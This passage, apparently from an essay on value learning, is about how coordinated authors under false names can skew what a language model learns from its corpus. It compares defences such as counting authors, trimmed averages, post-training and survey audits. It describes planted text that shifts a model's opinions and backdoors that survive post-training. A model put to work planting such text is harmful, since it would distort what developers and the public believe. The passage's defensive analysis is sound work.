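It also gives the advocate a reason to invent 249 other people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term, John Douceur argued that a system can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities.

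A softer rule doesn't avoid the problem. Let f(n) be the total weight that a learner gives to an author of n documents. If volume is not to pay, f(n) must stay below some ceiling however large n becomes. If splitting documents among false names is not to pay, the rule also needs

n × f(1) ≤ f(n)

The left side grows without limit as n rises, so it eventually exceeds any ceiling unless f(1) is zero, in which case people who write only one document get no weight. For example, if a learner weighted authors by the square root of the number of documents they wrote, the advocate's 250 documents would have a weight of about 16 under one name, but 250 under 250 names.

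The reliability of counting authors depends on how expensive it is to create a false identity, and Westwood's survey-taking program needed only about five cents for each one. Checking identities against a passport or bank account would make them cost far more, but it would also silence an employee who wants to criticise an employer anonymously. Under a government that jails its critics, people may fear the same authority that verifies their identities.

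### A worked case

A trimmed average is another defence, and it needs no names. The learner discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose a learner wants to know how much extra tax households would pay each year for a bypass. It has 1,000 documents, each naming an amount, and a coordinated group wrote 200 of them. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

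- The other 800 documents come from 800 independent authors who answer honestly. Of these, 80 would pay nothing, 160 would pay €20, 320 would pay €40, 160 would pay €60 and 80 would pay €80.
- The group has ten members, who would each really pay €100 and who each write 20 documents.
- These 810 people are typical of everyone whose wishes matter, so the right answer is their average, €40.70.
- The learner reads every amount correctly and, when it counts authors, believes the names on the documents.
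- The trimmed average discards the highest fifth and the lowest fifth.

| Method | Group uses its own names and says €100 | Group uses its own names and says €1,000 | Group uses 200 names and says €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents | €52.00 | €232.00 | €52.00 |
| Average of authors | €40.70 | €51.90 | €52.00 |
| Trimmed average of documents | €49.30 | €49.30 | €49.30 |
| Trimmed average of authors | €40.40 | €40.40 | €49.30 |

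Counting authors gives exactly the right answer as long as the group is honest about both names and amounts. If each document is signed with a different name, counting authors does no better than counting documents.

Trimming the documents helps less than one might expect, because it discards the 200 lowest honest documents along with all 200 of the group's. Those honest documents include the ones from everyone who would pay nothing, so the average of the rest is too high. Trimming works better against exaggeration, since the group gains nothing by claiming €1,000 instead of €100. It stops protecting against this when the group's share of the documents exceeds the share that the learner trims. If the group wrote 25 percent of the documents and all of them said €1,000, it would push the trimmed average to about €130.

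Trimming the authors' answers is the best of the four methods if false names are expensive. But it leaves the group's ten members with almost no influence on the result even when they are honest, a drawback the table doesn't show. When a few people have much more at stake than everyone else, as these ten might if they live on the road that the lorries now use, trimming removes the answers the learner most needs.

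Trimming is also hard to apply to a language model. A survey answer is a number, but most documents don't come with one, so a developer would first have to score each author's position with another model. That model's own slant would affect who gets trimmed. But a developer who announces a trimming rule and keeps to it also gives authors less incentive to exaggerate, for the reasons Frankel and Kartik set out.

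### Correction in post-training

Developers can also leave the corpus alone and correct the model through post-training. They rely on this remedy most, and it works on the subjects it covers. Post-training removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, although some backdoors in other experiments survived it.

The first limit is coverage, because developers write examples for subjects where they expect trouble, such as abortion, and not for obscure ones, such as a rivalry between two local bus companies. Planted text has the most influence on obscure subjects, and people are also least likely to correct it there.

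The second limit is that post-training replaces a distorted opinion with the one the developer or raters prefer. If planted text has raised a model's estimate of support for a policy from 50 to 60 percent, training the model not to take sides keeps the bias out of the opinions it states. But this training doesn't reveal that the right figure was 50, and the model may still rely on the wrong one when it plans or predicts how people will react.

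Talkie shows how easily post-training can overwrite what a model learned from its corpus. Levine and colleagues wanted a model free of modern influence, so they began its post-training with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But they then used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. An earlier, smaller version trained this way answered in listicles. The researchers accept that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period.

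Luo and colleagues took more care to avoid this. They used modern models to help write the questions and select the examples, but each answer could use only words from a particular passage published before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A developer could do something similar for present-day values by training a model to answer with what identifiable people have written, though the resulting assistant couldn't say anything those people hadn't.

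### Checking against other evidence

All these remedies are meant to improve the text or the model. A developer can also test the result against evidence that doesn't come from the web.

Surveys are the most direct check. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares the values in a model's output with those recorded by the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. It describes how GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, shifted the values in texts it summarised, including a section of Australia's firearms law, towards those that dominated its mostly American training data. Summaries that change laws in this way will misrepresent what Australians have chosen, even though no individual summary would have looked like evidence about public opinion.

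In the bypass example, a survey of 400 randomly chosen households would put the average within about €2 of the truth, if people answered honestly. That is easily precise enough to reject the €52 estimate from counting documents, but not to reliably detect the €1 errors that slow drift produces. The sample must also be random. A developer who recruits volunteers online may get answers from programs like Westwood's. Interviewers who visit randomly chosen addresses will at least get their answers from people.

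Even an accurate survey can't replace learning from text, because it can include perhaps a hundred questions and a model has to deal with millions of situations. Surveys are better used to audit the model. The developer picks questions at random, compares the model's estimates with the survey results, and uses the typical error to judge how far to trust the model on questions that no survey has covered. Some of the questions should be about obscure subjects, because a model that matches public opinion on abortion may still be badly wrong about a proposed bypass.

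Historical models are harder to check. Yakura and colleagues took their questions from polls, the earliest from 1936, six years after Talkie's cutoff. No modern-style opinion polls exist for the 1913 model.

Deliberation can show what people think after hearing both sides of a question, which an ordinary survey can't. Organisers choose people at random, give them balanced information and let them discuss the question for several days before they vote. Ireland did this with 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and both the citizens and the voters favoured a more liberal law. The method helps a value learner separate these considered views from what people think after one conversation with a slanted chatbot. Deliberation is slow and expensive, and whoever writes the briefing papers has some of the power of a source filter.

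People's actions are often harder to fake than their writing. The group's members can claim that they would pay €1,000, but if the council offers residents the chance to contribute, few of them will hand over the money. Votes, purchases and moves to another town all take money, time or effort, so they are a good check on exaggeration, but they are poor evidence of what people would do if they could afford it. A family that stays beside the busy road may want the bypass more than anyone but have no money to contribute or to move. Observing choices also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since someone who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke or may want to stop.

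These checks are most useful when their results differ from the text or from one another. If the corpus and the survey both indicate strong support for the bypass but residents vote it down, the developer knows that at least one of the three is misleading and can look for the reason. Agreement among all three is more reassuring, except on subjects that people now mostly discuss with chatbots, where the same model may have influenced the documents, the survey answers and the vote.
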